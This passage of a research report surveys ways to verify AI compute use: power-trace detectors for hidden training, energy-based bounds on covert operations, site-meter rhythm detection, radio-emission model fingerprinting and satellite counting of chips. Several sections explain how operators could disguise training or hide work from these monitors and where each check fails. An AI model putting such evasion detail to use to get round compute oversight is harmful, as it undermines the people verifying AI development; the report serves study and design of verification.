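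The other kind of failure produces no warning, so a lack of alarms is not enough to show that nothing is hidden. An operator can corrupt the reference by running training while inspectors think they are recording permitted work. The detector may then accept hidden training as normal, without raising extra alarms on declared work that would reveal the problem. The verifier can cause the same failure by setting the threshold wrong, even if the operator doesn't cheat.

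Arms inspectors have faced this problem too. They can confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead by comparing its radiation with that of a template, a warhead that everyone accepts as real. The comparison proves little if the template is a fake, and the hard part is proving that it is real. With a GPU, inspectors would similarly have to watch the recording closely enough to be sure that only the declared program is running. Scher and Thiergart say it is still unclear how much access that would take.

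Kimpson also recommends making the recordings over several days. When the references came from about four minutes of inference on one day, the detector flagged an average of 29% of the inference recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. The verifier should also run known training periodically to check that the detector catches it. In this test, a working detector flagged all of the undisguised training, while one that had silently failed flagged only 0.17%. A weakened detector can still catch undisguised training but miss training that more closely resembles inference, so the test has to include disguised work as well.

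The study is small in other ways. The smallest model Gargiulo and Kulp recorded had about 24 times as many parameters as this one, which ran on a single GPU. Frontier training uses many thousands of GPUs. A commercial operator might serve dozens of models to a varying number of users, and the reference would have to include each kind of work. Kimpson did not test how quickly the reference would grow. A larger one would presumably accept a wider range of currents, which might make it easier to disguise a workload.

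None of the disguises was designed to evade this particular detector, either. Kimpson did not test the disguise that had caused the most trouble for Gargiulo and Kulp and for Rahman and Tajdari, in which brief updates to a small part of the model are scattered through long stretches of inference. Even without it, the least suspicious window from the side-by-side runs scored 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629.

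### Why one energy reading fits many amounts of computation

Checking what kind of work a chip did does not show how much of it the chip did. Kimpson's detector accepts both inference and idling, so it would not flag an operator who declared ten hours of inference and ran twenty. The verifier would have to time the inference separately, and would still not know how many operations the chip had performed. Rules with a threshold such as 10^26 operations depend on that number.

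Energy looks like a natural way to count operations, because every operation uses some and a meter can add it up without any help from the operator's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how well this would do against an operator who is trying to hide something. They start from a simple equation:

power = energy per operation × operation rate + overhead

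The operation rate is the number of additions and multiplications per second. The overhead is the power that goes to everything else, such as current leaking through idle transistors. Over a period of time, the same equation gives the total energy:

total energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead energy

The meter measures only the total on the left. The verifier could subtract the overhead and divide by the energy per operation to get the number of operations if both were fixed, but both vary, and the operator influences them.

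If a GPU uses 280 joules in one second and 80 of them are overhead, the remaining 200 joules could have powered 100 trillion operations at 2 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule) or 200 trillion at 1 picojoule each. The GPU in this study, an NVIDIA A100, can do up to 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so both counts are possible, as is any count in between. A more accurate meter would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is in how much energy each operation used.

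The energy per operation varies because some operations cause much more switching in the chip's circuits than others. The number format matters most: on the A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that changing only the format, from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, altered the energy per operation by a factor of about 13.5, compared with 1.9 for changing only the numbers' values. The chip's voltage also matters, but they could not control it and assumed a factor of about 1.5. The numbers' location in memory made a difference of only 4%, although it would probably matter more for a program that spent most of its time fetching data.

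The values being multiplied affect power draw even though the chip performs the same number of multiplications either way. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) had shown this on the same type of GPU in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*. They multiplied square matrices with about 16,000 rows, first filling each matrix with random numbers and then with a single repeated number. The GPU drew about 398 watts with the random matrices and 239 with the repetitive ones. When the same number keeps arriving, the inputs to the multiplying circuits hardly change, so those circuits switch less. The random matrices also took about 4% longer, so the GPU drew 67% more power while doing slightly less work per second.

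On newer chips, the values being processed can also affect how long a calculation takes. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports a short test on an NVIDIA B300, in which replacing random values with zeros cut the time for one set of matrix multiplications by 39%. The test did not record power or clock speed, so the cause is uncertain. One possibility is that random values push the chip to its power limit, which makes it slow down. A verifier who knows the size of a calculation therefore can't assume that it always takes the same time.

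### How much work could be hidden

Kimpson and colleagues express the uncertainty as a number, β (beta). It is the largest amount of hidden computation consistent with the energy reading, as a share of the most the machine could have done in the same period at full speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the hidden work could be up to a tenth of that maximum.

They give the verifier some help from the start. The meter is perfectly accurate, nobody has tampered with it, and the verifier has some way to confirm that the declared work really ran in the declared format. The remaining question is how much else might have run alongside it. For an A100 whose declared work uses 16-bit numbers, the answer depends on these figures:

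| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules | 16-bit matrix multiplication with different values and memory use |
| Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules | The extra energy from adding 8-bit multiplications of zeros to a fixed ten-second run |
| Uncertainty in the overhead | 41.2 watts | The range from a card with no program loaded to one that had just finished heavy work, with an allowance for meter error |
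| Top speed, declared format | 312 trillion operations a second | NVIDIA's specification for 16-bit numbers |
| Top speed, hidden format | 624 trillion operations a second | NVIDIA's specification for 8-bit numbers |

Energy sets the first limit on hidden work. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could have produced, including honest work with demanding numbers and a high overhead. If the declared work actually used less, the difference could have powered something else. Each declared operation leaves up to 2.19 − 1.10 = 1.09 picojoules unexplained, and a hidden operation may need only 0.51. The number of hidden operations that each declared one could cover is therefore:

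s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

The uncertain overhead adds more. Running hidden operations at 312 trillion a second would take 0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion = 159 watts, and 41.2 watts is about a quarter of that:

b = 41.2 / 159 ≈ 0.26

If the declared work uses a share h of the machine's capacity, then energy limits the hidden work to

s × h + b

Time sets the second limit. The declared work keeps the machine busy for at least a share h of the period, which leaves 1 − h for anything else. In that time, the hidden work can run faster than the declared work if it uses a faster number format. The ratio of the two top speeds is γ (gamma) = 624 / 312 = 2, so time limits the hidden work to

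γ × (1 − h)

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. More declared work raises the energy limit, because it gives more cover, but lowers the time limit, because it leaves the machine less free. An operator can choose how much work to declare, so the verifier has to plan for the worst case, where the two limits are equal:

s × h + b = γ × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives (γ − b) / (s + γ) ≈ 0.42. Putting that back into either limit gives the largest value of β, which Kimpson and colleagues write as β*:

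β* = γ(s + b) / (s + γ) = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

Hidden work can exceed the machine's whole capacity, even while the machine does its declared work, because β measures capacity in 16-bit operations and the A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast. At the worst point, the declared work takes 42% of the time. Running 8-bit operations for the other 58% gives 1.16 times the machine's 16-bit capacity.

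An A100 running at its top 16-bit speed for a full day would do about 2.7 × 10^19 operations. In the worst case, the operator declares 1.1 × 10^19 operations and could hide another 3.1 × 10^19, almost three times as many, without contradicting the energy reading.

This estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that declared operations, hidden operations and the overhead can all use as little energy as possible at once, which no real program may achieve. In a test on another A100, Kimpson and colleagues showed that hidden work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity could pass the energy check. The true worst case for this GPU therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even the lower figure would be a serious gap in a rule that depends on counting operations.

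The gap is smaller if the verifier is worried only about frontier model training. Kimpson and colleagues consider 8-bit whole numbers unsuitable for such training and expect an operator to use a 16-bit format. A hidden 16-bit operation uses at least 0.76 picojoules and has no speed advantage, so β* falls to 0.66.

### What other checks add

A verifier with more than a meter can narrow the uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues calculate β* for a series of added checks and assumptions, each of which keeps the ones before it:

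| Added check or assumption | What changes in the calculation | β* |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the meter and the declared format | Nothing | 1.16 |
| Re-execution of the declared work, with the clock speed known | Unexplained energy per declared operation falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles a real language model | Lowest energy per hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
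| The card is in use for the whole period | Uncertainty in the overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Re-execution produces the largest absolute drop. The verifier runs the declared work again on its own hardware, with the same data, and measures how much energy the work needs, so the operator can no longer pass off low-energy calculations as high-energy ones.

But this works only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation, so a measurement at one speed doesn't apply at another. If the operator can choose the speed in secret, β* stays near 1 and the verifier gains almost nothing from re-execution. The chip could report its speed in a form the operator cannot alter, the facility could lock the speed, or an antenna near the rack might detect it. Kimpson and colleagues say that none of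 these methods is ready for use.

The 0.05 picojoules is also an assumption, which allows for small differences between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. When the researchers repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2 to 3%, which supports a small allowance for chips of the same model. The difference between chips from different manufacturers might be nearer 0.2 picojoules, which would make β* about 0.54.

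The next step, from 0.34 to 0.071, depends on what the operator wants to hide, which no instrument can check. The earlier figures allow for hidden multiplications of zeros, which use little energy but are useless. For a more realistic case, the researchers ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, on real text with 8-bit numbers. An operation used at least 2.53 picojoules in both configurations they tried, so the same spare energy would be enough for only about a fifth as many operations.

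That figure does not apply to useful work in general. Other AI programs could use less energy per operation, and the researchers did not measure mining, password guessing or attacks on ciphers. A verifier looking for hidden code-breaking would need new measurements before relying on 0.071.

The last step excludes cards with no program loaded from the widest range for the overhead. This is easier to justify, because a card that is working throughout the period can't have such a low overhead. It lowers β* to 0.059. About 70% of the remaining β* comes from the overhead, and if the verifier could measure the overhead directly on site, β* would fall to about 0.030.

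These differences could determine whether a hidden training run can exceed a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ten thousand A100s running for a year have a 16-bit capacity of about 10^26 operations. If the figures for one card applied to all of them, a β* of 1.16 would leave room for a hidden run above the threshold. A β* of 0.66 would limit the run to about 6.5 × 10^25 operations, and a β* of 0.059 would limit it to about 6 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

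Kimpson and colleagues have not shown that the figures can be scaled up in this way. The formula covers only one card at a time, and an operator with many cards could choose how to divide the declared work among them. The researchers measured only the A100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020, and read its energy use from the chip's own counter. An inspector would need a separate meter on the power supply. That meter would also register power conversion losses and some of the energy used for cooling, which would make the overhead more uncertain.

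### Pattern and total

Kimpson's detector catches 99.9% of hidden training, while an energy reading can miss a whole machine's worth of hidden work, because the two use different information from the same cable. The detector uses changes in the current within five seconds, regardless of how strong the current is. An energy total keeps only the average, so those changes are lost.

Inference and training can use the same amount of energy in an hour and still be easy to tell apart, because only training has a repeated dip in power for each update. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a regular rhythm is visible even in the combined power of a whole site. A program can also keep the same structure and perform the same operations but draw much more power because the numbers it processes have changed, as Bhalachandra and colleagues found with matrices. The verifier can therefore recognise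 the program from its structure but cannot use the power to count its operations.

The two methods could be combined. If a detector showed that undeclared work had run for no more than six minutes in a day, the verifier could multiply that time by the chip's top speed to get an upper limit on undeclared operations, without knowing the energy per operation. For an A100, the result is at most 2.2 × 10^17 operations in 8-bit format, or less than 1% of its daily 16-bit capacity. However, this limit would apply only to work that the detector recognised as undeclared, and would not cover extra inference of the declared kind or training disguised well enough to match the reference. Kimpson and colleagues leave the combination of time and energy to future work.

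## Readings from outside the machine room: simulated site meters and radio emissions

A verifier who isn't allowed to open a server might still be allowed to meter the cable that supplies the whole site. Readings taken there lack most of the detail that identifies a program on a single GPU. A large training run may still show up because thousands of chips speed up and slow down together, but the main evidence that a meter could detect one comes from simulations.

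### From the chip to the supply cable

While Gargiulo and Kulp's probe measured a single GPU, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes readings from whole racks. It covers a 150-megawatt data centre with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Each GPU rack holds 36 of them, along with CPUs, network equipment and fans. The rack's power supply averages its readings over one second, and Meta logs one of those averages every few seconds.

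A meter on the site's supply cable would measure the total power used by all five of Meta's buildings, including every job running in them and the cooling, which needs more power in summer. Power supplies also store a little energy, which smooths out the fastest changes before they reach the cable.

| Position | Example | Work combined in one reading | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Gargiulo and Kulp's probe | One GPU | 10 million a second |
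| Rack | Meta's power supplies | 36 GPUs and the equipment around them | One-second averages, logged every few seconds |
| Site | Kimpson and colleagues' simulated meter | Every job in the data centre | Between 20 a second and one every two seconds |

A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to register a rhythm properly. For the range in which the phases of a training step differ most clearly, that means at least 400 readings a second. Averaging removes more of the signal. If a chip repeats the same cycle of high and low power every second, all the one-second averages are the same. Heat changes even more slowly, so a thermal image from a satellite could not show the cycle.

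### Why thousands of chips can show what one does not

The GPUs in a large training run pause about once a second to exchange results. An H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds at each pause, according to *EasyRider* (2026).

Suppose each of 10,000 GPUs varies by 300 watts. If they all vary together, the site's power varies by 3 megawatts. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically varies by only about √10,000 = 100 times as much as one GPU, or 30 kilowatts. Synchronised work therefore stands out more at larger sites. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) predicts smaller swings from inference services because they usually divide their work among smaller groups of servers.

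The rhythm can be much weaker on a single card. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, the card drew about 370 watts, and its draw varied by only a few watts over the cycle because a card working alone never has to wait for others.

Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta has seen this effect at full scale: when most of a cluster works on one training job, the power swings of individual GPUs add up to large swings across the data centre. If 83,000 GPUs were each drawing 1,020 watts, the limit Meta chose, and all cut their draw by 30% at once, the site's power would fall by about 25 megawatts.

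### Following a rhythm that drifts

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether software could find this rhythm in simulated readings from a site meter. The main job used 90% of the computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. The software had to determine from five minutes of readings whether the main job was training or inference.

A search for one fixed rhythm works poorly because a real training run speeds up and slows down. The researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for following a faint tone as its pitch changes. The software cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds. For each slice, it measures the strength of 23 possible rhythms, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, and compares each with the median for that slice.

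It then looks for the best path through the slices, choosing one rhythm in each. A path earns points for strong rhythms and loses one point for every step it takes to a neighbouring rhythm:

score = (points for strength − steps between rhythms) / number of slices

The points are logarithmic, so a rhythm about 2.7 times as strong as the middle value earns one point. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the standard Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Training produces a strong rhythm whose speed changes gradually, so a path can follow it while losing few points. In simulated inference, strong rhythms with unrelated speeds come and go, and a path loses too many points by jumping between them. One inference example scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

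With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, including all of those whose rhythm drifted moderately and 96% of those with the largest drift tested. A search for a fixed rhythm found 98% of the runs with no drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

Two readings a second were enough, as long as each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and one-second averages lowered it almost as much even when the meter reported 20 times a second. The verifier could not rely on rack logs like Meta's, which average over a full second and record only some of the averages. Many meters also filter out rhythms that are too fast for their reporting rate, and a meter that does this would need to report about 3.4 times a second.

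### From five minutes to a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms daily at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into a single decision. They compare each window's score with 5,000 windows that lack the main training run and calculate p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. The window then contributes a factor of

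1 / (2√p)

and the software multiplies the factors together as the day goes on. It raises an alarm if the product passes 1,000. A window that outscores all 5,000 contributes a factor of about 35, so two in a row are enough. An ordinary window, with p = 0.5, contributes about 0.7 and makes an alarm less likely.

The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a day, the combined test still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In experiments with a language model of 30 million parameters, two versions of the disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same loss, a measure of the model's error, by 93% and 267%. The increase could be different for frontier models, which are thousands of times larger.

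All the detection rates come from simulated readings. The simulated training load uses a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). They based it on published power measurements but had no site-level recordings to check it against. The inference part is weaker because Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves from descriptions of how such services schedule their work. They tried to make it hard to distinguish from training, but if real inference has a steadier rhythm, the false-alarm rate could be much higher than 1%. The method is also designed to detect only training that keeps its chips synchronized.

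### Other work with the same rhythm

The software detects a repeating schedule, which workloads other than training can also have. Kimpson and colleagues gave three more elaborate classifiers simulated readings from five loads that do not produce a trained model. The loads included a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference with requests arriving in regular waves, and a power controller that kept switching between two levels. Each classifier labelled each load as training in at least 97% of the recordings.

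The controller is a realistic worry. The A100 in their laboratory oscillated at between 0.31 and 0.45 cycles a second whenever its work varied. Oscillations from thousands of separate controllers would probably drift out of step and largely cancel out, but a site's larger equipment can oscillate too. *Large Loads* (2026), from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of power engineers, describes a data centre where 40 backup power units began to oscillate under heavy load. The operator had to adjust their controls to stop it. A verifier would need to learn a site's normal oscillations before treating a new one as suspicious.

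Some scientific simulations also alternate between calculating and exchanging results across many machines. So does one stage of factoring very large numbers to break codes, when run on a cluster. Either might set off the alarm if each cycle took about a second. Password guessing and bitcoin mining probably would not, because their machines don't need to wait for each other.

### Readings from real AI sites

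Companies rarely publish measurements from large AI sites, which would settle some of these doubts. Ko and Zhu and the 2026 study of forced oscillations both lacked enough real data. Meta's account is a valuable exception, but it also reveals a problem for the verifier.

Power swings of this size can damage equipment and destabilize the grid, so Meta wrote software to remove them. When a GPU's power is about to dip, the software keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy with meaningless calculations, which can draw nearly 800 watts. Ardestani and colleagues report that on a cluster that filled a whole site, the software completely removed the pulses from training and slowed the work by less than 3%. A verifier measuring power at the supply cable could then miss a training run that nobody was trying to hide.

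When Kimpson and colleagues simulated filling in the dips in a similar way, their software still found every run. The two results may not conflict, because a rhythm too weak to concern a grid engineer can still be strong enough for a sensitive detector to pick up. Testing this would require running the detector on readings from a site like Meta's.

Other companies may smooth the power with batteries or similar equipment. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that spreads sudden changes over 30 seconds or more. A simple 30-second average would leave only about 1% of a one-second swing. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the storage and the chips, where the swing is still present. This placement would help when a battery serves the whole building, but not with Meta's software, which changes the chip's own power draw.

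Grid operators have their own reasons to install fast meters. ESIG recommends monitoring data centres with phasor measurement units, which typically report 30 or more times a second. That is more than fast enough for the simulated method, so a utility might already have useful recordings of a site. A verifier would still need permission to see them and some assurance that nobody had altered them.

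An observer can learn little about workloads from the best-known disturbances. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that in July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia made data centres drop about 1,500 megawatts of load across 25 to 30 substations. Their equipment had reacted to the change in voltage. ESIG says that ordinary data centres, AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines are all built to the same computer voltage limits, so a data centre running payroll might disconnect in much the same way as one training an AI model.

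### Whether mining has a recognisable load

ESIG describes the power draw of ordinary data centres as stable, and that of cryptocurrency mines as stable except when prices make them cut back. An observer therefore cannot tell the two apart from a flat meter reading. ESIG calls AI training highly variable and AI inference moderately variable. These are general descriptions, not recordings, and ESIG warns that they will not fit every site.

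Shutdowns at high electricity prices are a better clue that a site is mining bitcoin. A mining machine that draws 3,500 watts uses 84 kilowatt-hours a day. If it earned $6 of bitcoin a day, it would lose money whenever electricity cost more than about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and its owner would want to switch it off. A GPU that rents for $2 an hour and uses 1.1 kilowatts would still be worth running at $1 per kilowatt-hour. An observer could compare a site's hourly consumption with published electricity prices over a summer and see whether the load repeatedly fell at about the same price. An ordinary billing meter would be enough for this, though it is far too slow to detect training.

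If a site's load fell when electricity prices rose, that would show that the work was worth little compared with its electricity and could stop at short notice. Cryptocurrency mining is the obvious candidate, but AI companies can also postpone some of their work, and ESIG lists AI data centres as potentially flexible. A miner with a fixed-price contract might not shut down even when prices rise. An intelligence agency guessing passwords would also have little reason to stop, so its steady load could look like that of an ordinary data centre.

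A mine might be a poor place to hide a training run. If 900 GPUs each varied their power draw by 300 watts in unison once a second, the total swing would be 270 kilowatts, less than 1% of the load of a 35-megawatt mine. But the mining machines' draw would be nearly constant, so a sensitive meter might detect the swing more easily there than in a busy data centre. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this.

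### Radio signals from a GPU

Changing currents also produce magnetic fields and radio waves. The magnetic field close to a cable gives a clean signal, but it weakens quickly with distance. Maia, Xiao and colleagues used this field in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022) to work out the structure of AI models running on a GPU. Their sensor had to be within millimetres of the card's power cable, so the method required access to the machine.

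Radio waves travel further. In February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented an attack called ModelSpy in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the magnetic mining detector. A GPU's memory and other components constantly give off radio waves, which strengthen or weaken as the chip reads and writes data. An antenna can pick up these changes much as an AM radio picks up a voice, and the equipment fits in a 20-litre backpack.

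An AI model calculates in successive stages called layers, and the type of layer affects how the chip uses memory. ModelSpy is designed to identify the number of layers, their types and settings such as their size. The researchers trained it on recordings from 2,560 model designs and tested it on 260 others, using five consumer GPUs, usually from one metre away. It identified the correct layer type 97.6% of the time and got 94% of the settings right.

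Xiao and colleagues also tested one GPU, the RTX 3060 Ti, under different conditions. Accuracy in identifying layer types was still 86.7% or better at five metres but fell to 42.3% at seven. They put the working range at six metres, though a larger dish antenna worked from more than ten metres in a preliminary test. Walls of wood, glass or concrete made little difference, and accuracy through them was about 96%. A Wi-Fi router one metre from the computer had a larger effect, reducing accuracy to 88.4%.

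In *Kraken*, Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used a probe held close to the chip to extract weights (parameters) from a small network. They also placed antennas 25 and 100 centimetres from an RTX 4090, with glass in the way at the greater distance. Using hundreds of thousands of recordings from these antennas, they found only that the radio signal depended on the weights, and did not extract them. Their proposed attack assumes that the attacker already knows the model's design.

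### Why a full hall is a different problem

ModelSpy works out which layers an AI model has, on the assumption that the GPU is running one. It has no category for mining or password guessing, so given the signal from a mining program, it might return a list of layers that do not exist. The recordings also contained only inference, so they do not show whether an antenna could distinguish inference from training.

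ModelSpy works best when the attacker knows the type of GPU and has recordings from one like it. Average accuracy fell to 70.5% when the researchers trained it on one generation of GPUs and tested it on another. They did not test data-centre GPUs, which often have a different kind of memory mounted beside the processor, so their emissions may differ.

The greatest obstacle is probably that racks hold many GPUs close together. The tests used one computer with one GPU, while a Meta rack contains 36. From a corridor six metres away, all 36 are at nearly the same distance, and their signals would overlap with those from neighbouring racks. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals of GPUs that share a large model, but leave this for future work.

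An observer who only wanted to detect training would not need to separate the GPUs' signals. If thousands of GPUs calculated and communicated in step, the hall's combined radio signal might rise and fall about once a second, as its power draw does. An outsider could then look for that rhythm without access to the supply cable. But the same non-training loads could produce a similar rhythm, and none of these experiments recorded a whole hall's emissions.

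## Supply records and satellite images: counting chips instead of reading their work

An observer who cannot tell what a site's chips are doing can still count them and work out the most computation they could have done. If that maximum is below a legal threshold, the site did not exceed the threshold, whatever it was running.

### What a count can rule out

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they can do at most

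10,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 operations

A training run that used only those chips and fitted within the 90 days could not have reached 10^26 operations. A real run would fall well short of the chips' theoretical maximum because they are idle some of the time.

The ceiling depends on the number format. If the chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, the ceiling rises to about 1.6 × 10^26 and the observer can no longer rule out a run above the threshold. *Methodology*, in which the research group Epoch AI explains how it tracks data centres, gives a reason to use the higher figure. As far as the group knows, most frontier training runs now use an 8-bit format with fractional parts.

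The result also applies only to those 90 days and that site. Even at the slower speed, the same chips would reach 10^26 operations in 116 days, so a run that started before the 90 days or continued after them could cross the threshold. A run shared with another site could cross it sooner.

The ceiling applies to all of the site's work combined. It would be the same whether the operator used the chips to train one AI model, run a thousand weather forecasts or search for passwords. Compute accounting tries to narrow down the possibilities by subtracting declared work, but it needs the operator's cooperation.

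### Following chips from the factory to the customer

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so an observer can estimate a country's total from production and sales without locating the buildings that house them. But sales figures often give revenue rather than the number of chips, and the first buyer may not be the final one.

The supply of parts can also limit how many AI chips are made. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory mounted beside the processor. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and will get about 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's chips would then provide about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but still only about 11% of the computing power. This is a forecast, and a secret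 stockpile or a chip design that needed less memory would weaken it.

Customs records and export licences list a declared product, buyer and destination. They are useful when exporters declare their shipments honestly, but a smuggler can mislabel the chips or sell them to a front company. A licence also shows only that an official allowed a shipment, not where the chips went afterwards.

A registry would track each chip by serial number through later sales, if every owner reported them. Some governments are starting to collect some of this information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then check the two figures against each other.

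### Estimating a site's capacity from above

Permits often give the earliest details of a site. In the United States, data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists how many there are and the power of each. Companies often buy enough generators to run the whole site, but some buy far fewer, especially at the largest AI data centres. Plans also change after approval, and many local governments do not put their documents online.

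The power connection is another clue to size. A substation or a row of gas turbines is easy to see from above, but it may have spare capacity for buildings not yet built. Epoch AI compared six sources on OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Cooling equipment is the best guide to what a site can run now. Epoch AI's analysts count the cooling units and fans in satellite images, preferably ones with pixels no more than 30 centimetres across. They estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, then calculate:

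IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computers and network equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. Calculating from the water flow in a permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

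The analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing the building's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. An H100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2023, draws up to 700 watts alone and about 1,450 watts with that share. If they do not know the chip model, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

The method can produce large errors if the analysts misidentify the equipment. They mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for it, which was impossible for its size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

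Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. But it fitted its cooling model to some of the same sites it used to check its errors, so the errors could be larger at unfamiliar sites. Even a factor of 1.4 can matter near a threshold. If the site with 10,000 chips really had 14,000, its 90-day ceiling would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations instead of 7.8 × 10^25.

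### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, applies this method to a site that outsiders have little hope of inspecting. It estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, measured by the chips' combined top speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

The analysts got most of their dates from satellite images. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured fringes in the picture. The analysts treated these fringes as a sign that a building was running.

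| Date | What the images showed | IT power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, with fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Vapour above Building 1; a crane and no vapour at Building 4 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4's fans turning and cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5's fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |

The images could not show which chips were inside. The analysts estimated that Huawei was using two of its own models, the Ascend 910B and 910C. They also assumed that about 76% of the rack space was in use, a figure reported for the wider Horinger development area. If these buildings were full, the estimate would rise by almost a third. Turning fans do not show how full a hall is, because they can also run when it is half empty.

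At full theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the site could perform 10^26 operations in about a week. If its chips ran half as fast in the format used for training, it would need about two weeks. Even if the chip count were off by 40%, Huawei could still exceed the threshold there, but the images don't show whether it has. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the site has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

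Even the identity of the chips' owner can be uncertain. Another site in Inner Mongolia, run by the data-centre company VNET, is larger than Horinger, with an estimated 123,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists the site's chips as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance. VNET has said the campus is meant for large language models and handles requests related to training. That description is better evidence of the site's purpose than anything in the images, but it comes from the operator.

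As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. The range is wide partly because nobody knows the exact world total. The missing capacity is not necessarily secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Other analysts may find the work hard to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images.

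### When a bitcoin mine becomes an AI data centre

Many bitcoin miners have land with a large working grid connection, which AI companies are short of. In June 2024 Core Scientific, one of the biggest American miners, announced 12-year contracts to host about 200 megawatts of GPUs for the cloud company CoreWeave, partly by converting mining sites. An observer who still listed those sites as mines would have missed the AI capacity there.

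The change can be large even at an ordinary 35-megawatt mine, whose machines cannot train a model. If the new owner used 25 megawatts for computers and the rest for cooling and losses, the same power connection could run about 17,000 H100s. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would reach 10^26 operations in 68 days.

The substation would look the same after the conversion, and the walls might too, but the cooling usually changes. Many mines blow outside air past the machines with large wall fans, while the densest AI racks need liquid cooling, with chillers or cooling towers outside. Backup generators are another sign. Miners seldom pay for them because a power cut loses only a few hours' coins, but an AI customer may insist on them. Generators require a permit in much of the United States, so an observer might learn of the conversion from the permit before any GPUs arrive. New fibre-optic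 cables would be harder to see from above. Once the GPUs are running, the site may no longer shut down when electricity becomes expensive.

These signs appear only if the new owner wants a good data centre. Someone who wanted to hide the conversion could buy air-cooled GPU servers, spread them thinly through the old sheds and do without generators. The work would stop at every power cut and the chips might overheat in summer, but the site would still look like a mine in satellite images. If the mine already used GPUs to earn Pearl, the operator could switch to AI without changing anything outside.

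### Chips that go missing

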